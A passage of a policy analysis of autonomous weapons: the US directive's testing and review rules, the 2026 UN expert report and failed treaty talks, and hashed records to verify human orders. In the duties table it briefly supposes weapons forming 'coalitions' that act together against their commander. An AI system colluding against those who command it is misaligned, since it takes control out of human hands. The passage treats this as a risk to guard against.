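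The directive comes close in one passage, which requires testers to identify any new "operating states" when software changes after the first operational tests. Changes to the "state transition matrix" may require testing the whole system again. This matrix describes how the system can move between states, as the table of six events did for the toy weapon, and a model checker searches this kind of structure. The directive calls for testers to use the "best-available" methods and gives modelling and simulation as examples. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, an official could reasonably argue that the best available methods include proofs, at least for small components.

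The directive also allows some risk. It requires armed forces to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and distinguishes this from avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Confirming that a shared fault occurs in no more than one in 1,000 missions would take about 3,000 missions without a failure, which few programmes could run for every update.

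### Senior review and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for research and engineering. The weapon needs a second approval before troops use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. A changed version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

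Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review but must still meet the other requirements. They include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by hitting equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles seems to fit the second description, so a new system of the same kind might not need the review, despite the shootdowns of 2003.

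The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The armed forces must still test the weapon and allow for human judgment, but a waiver makes it easier to neglect these duties because senior officials use the review to confirm that they have been carried out. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

Once a weapon is approved, combatant commanders must use it in keeping with its design, testing and approval. These commanders would include the head of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

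### How the duties match the four failures

The directive lists coding errors, jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. It also lists "faulty human-machine interaction", which partly covers misread orders. The list does not include weapons acting together against their commander.

| Duty | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Software defects, lost links | Rare faults that no test triggers |
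| Analysis of emergent behaviour | Coalitions | How to search for them, and how thoroughly |
| Retesting after changes | Defects introduced by updates | Urgent fixes may arrive late |
| Limits on time and area | Lost links | Wrong targets inside the limits |
| Stop or ask the operator | Lost links, some misread orders | Misreadings that raise no alarm |
| Clear displays and feedback | Misread orders | True reports that mislead when combined |
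| A way to deactivate the weapon | Any failure the operator notices | The operator may need a working link |
| Fast reprogramming | Known software defects | Missions already under way |
| Senior review | All four, before use | Exemptions and waivers |

Coalitions get the least attention. The directive does not specify whether an analysis of emergent behaviour means checking every combination of eight drones or running a few simulations.

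### The UN text of September 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Its group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement would be binding.

It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In a network, one vehicle's sensor may find a target that a distant program validates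 and another vehicle attacks. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can determine in advance exactly which parts make up the weapon, and equipment that is not itself a weapon may need a legal review.

This vagueness could cause trouble for lawyers, but the broad wording works well for weapons under central command because it can cover the drones and the headquarters software that picks their targets as one weapon. The US directive does not clearly do this.

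The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specifies how people exercise them, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

States agreed less than the shared wording suggests. A United Nations transcript records that Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that these phrases create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough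 to negotiate from. More than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### The failed attempt to start treaty negotiations

In September, states set out what they wanted from the convention's review conference in November:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control, and states should negotiate a protocol now |
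| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own forms of human control |
| Türkiye | The experts' work should not lead to a binding treaty |
| China | States should agree by consensus on a mandate acceptable to all |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate should build on the report and keep broad support |

The United States has also opposed a new binding treaty, on the grounds that existing law is sufficient.

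The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, more than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate one within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations.

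### Why a ban would be hard to verify

Even if states agreed on a ban, they would struggle to check that others were obeying it. They can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot tell that way whether a drone waits for a pilot's approval or attacks by itself, because the difference may be one setting in its software. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each target.

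Inspectors could examine the hardware, which occasionally shows signs of autonomy, such as the missing control antenna on the Russian Molniya drone. But a state could hide such a drone's autonomy by fitting an antenna and never using it.

Inspectors could also ask to read the software, but no general method can verify arbitrary code, and the owner could install a different program after they left. States may also refuse to share their code. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

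Watching an attack also does not show whether a person or the drone itself chose the target, because the drone looks the same from the ground either way. In 2021 a UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously.

The wording of a ban is a further problem because the UN description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A ban on that capability would cover many drones that armed forces now operate with human approval. If only its use were banned, states could keep those drones and break the ban by changing a setting.

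### Sealed records of human orders

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the human's part in an attack instead of the weapon's software. A state would keep tamper-proof records of what the operator saw and ordered, so that it could later show that a person had ordered the attack. Cryptography makes this possible without revealing military secrets straight away:

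1. After an attack, the state calculates a hash of the record, which is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record. Nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same hash.
2. It sends only the hash to the treaty organisation, which cannot work out the record from it.
3. If somebody later questions the attack, the state hands over the record.
4. Inspectors calculate the hash again. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the state sent the hash.

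Inspectors would not have to check every attack. Suppose that a state carries out 10,000 attacks and has no valid record for 1 percent of them. If inspectors demand the records of 300 attacks chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only if inspectors have a complete list of attacks. A cheating state would leave autonomous attacks off it, and inspectors would have to find them through witness accounts and wreckage.

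A matching hash also does not prove that the record was true when it was made. Software could enter "operator approved" without an operator's approval. Requiring the operator's digital signature would help against a faulty weapon, but a dishonest government could give the signing key to a machine.

A record also cannot prove that the operator thought about the decision. An operator who approves a target every five seconds produces 720 valid records an hour. The timestamps would reveal that pace, but an operator who waits a minute before approving every target would look careful.

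The records would be most useful for investigating misread orders, because they could show that the commander ordered an attack on a truck and the drone hit a bus. They would be less useful if a coalition had misled the commander, since the order would be genuine. After a lost link, some of the evidence might be missing, because an attack drone destroys its memory when it explodes and cannot send a record through a jammed radio.

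### Whether a technical guarantee would be enough

Even if engineers could guarantee that a weapon attacked only lawful targets its commander had authorised, people who want human control for different reasons would disagree about whether to allow it.

Supporters of certification could accept such a weapon. The compulsory proofs that Englert and colleagues proposed are a strict version of certification, and the US senior review is a looser one. Certification can find faults before anyone gets hurt, and one approval can cover every identical copy. But the enemy keeps changing the conditions. In a war like the one in Ukraine, new forms of jamming could create conditions that a weapon's approval doesn't cover within weeks, and commanders would be under pressure to ask for waivers.

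In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported setting a minimum level of human involvement by law, so that a person would have to take part however well the weapon performed. A law is harder to remove than a directive. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive by itself, and the president gave it only 90 days to update it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

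The minimum is hard to choose. If a person must approve each target, the law would forbid a drone from searching for targets after jamming has cut it off from its operator. If approving an area for several hours is enough, most autonomous weapons would meet the minimum. A minimum that counts approvals would also allow an operator to give one every five seconds.

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky object even to weapons that would obey the law better than people do. The law of war allows soldiers to kill in many situations where a decent person might hold back. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, so a weapon ordered to attack every lawful target would have fired.

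Engineers could give a weapon stricter rules than the law requires, but someone would have to foresee cases like the man with the trousers. However, soldiers also kill prisoners and civilians out of anger or fear, which a weapon that reliably obeyed the law would not do. It is hard to know how often soldiers show mercy compared with how often they commit crimes, so the objection does not prove that such weapons would make war crueller overall.

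If a government orders a thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd of its own citizens, some may refuse. A thousand drones proven to always obey their commander would all fire, unless their builders had also given them a rule that the commander could not override.
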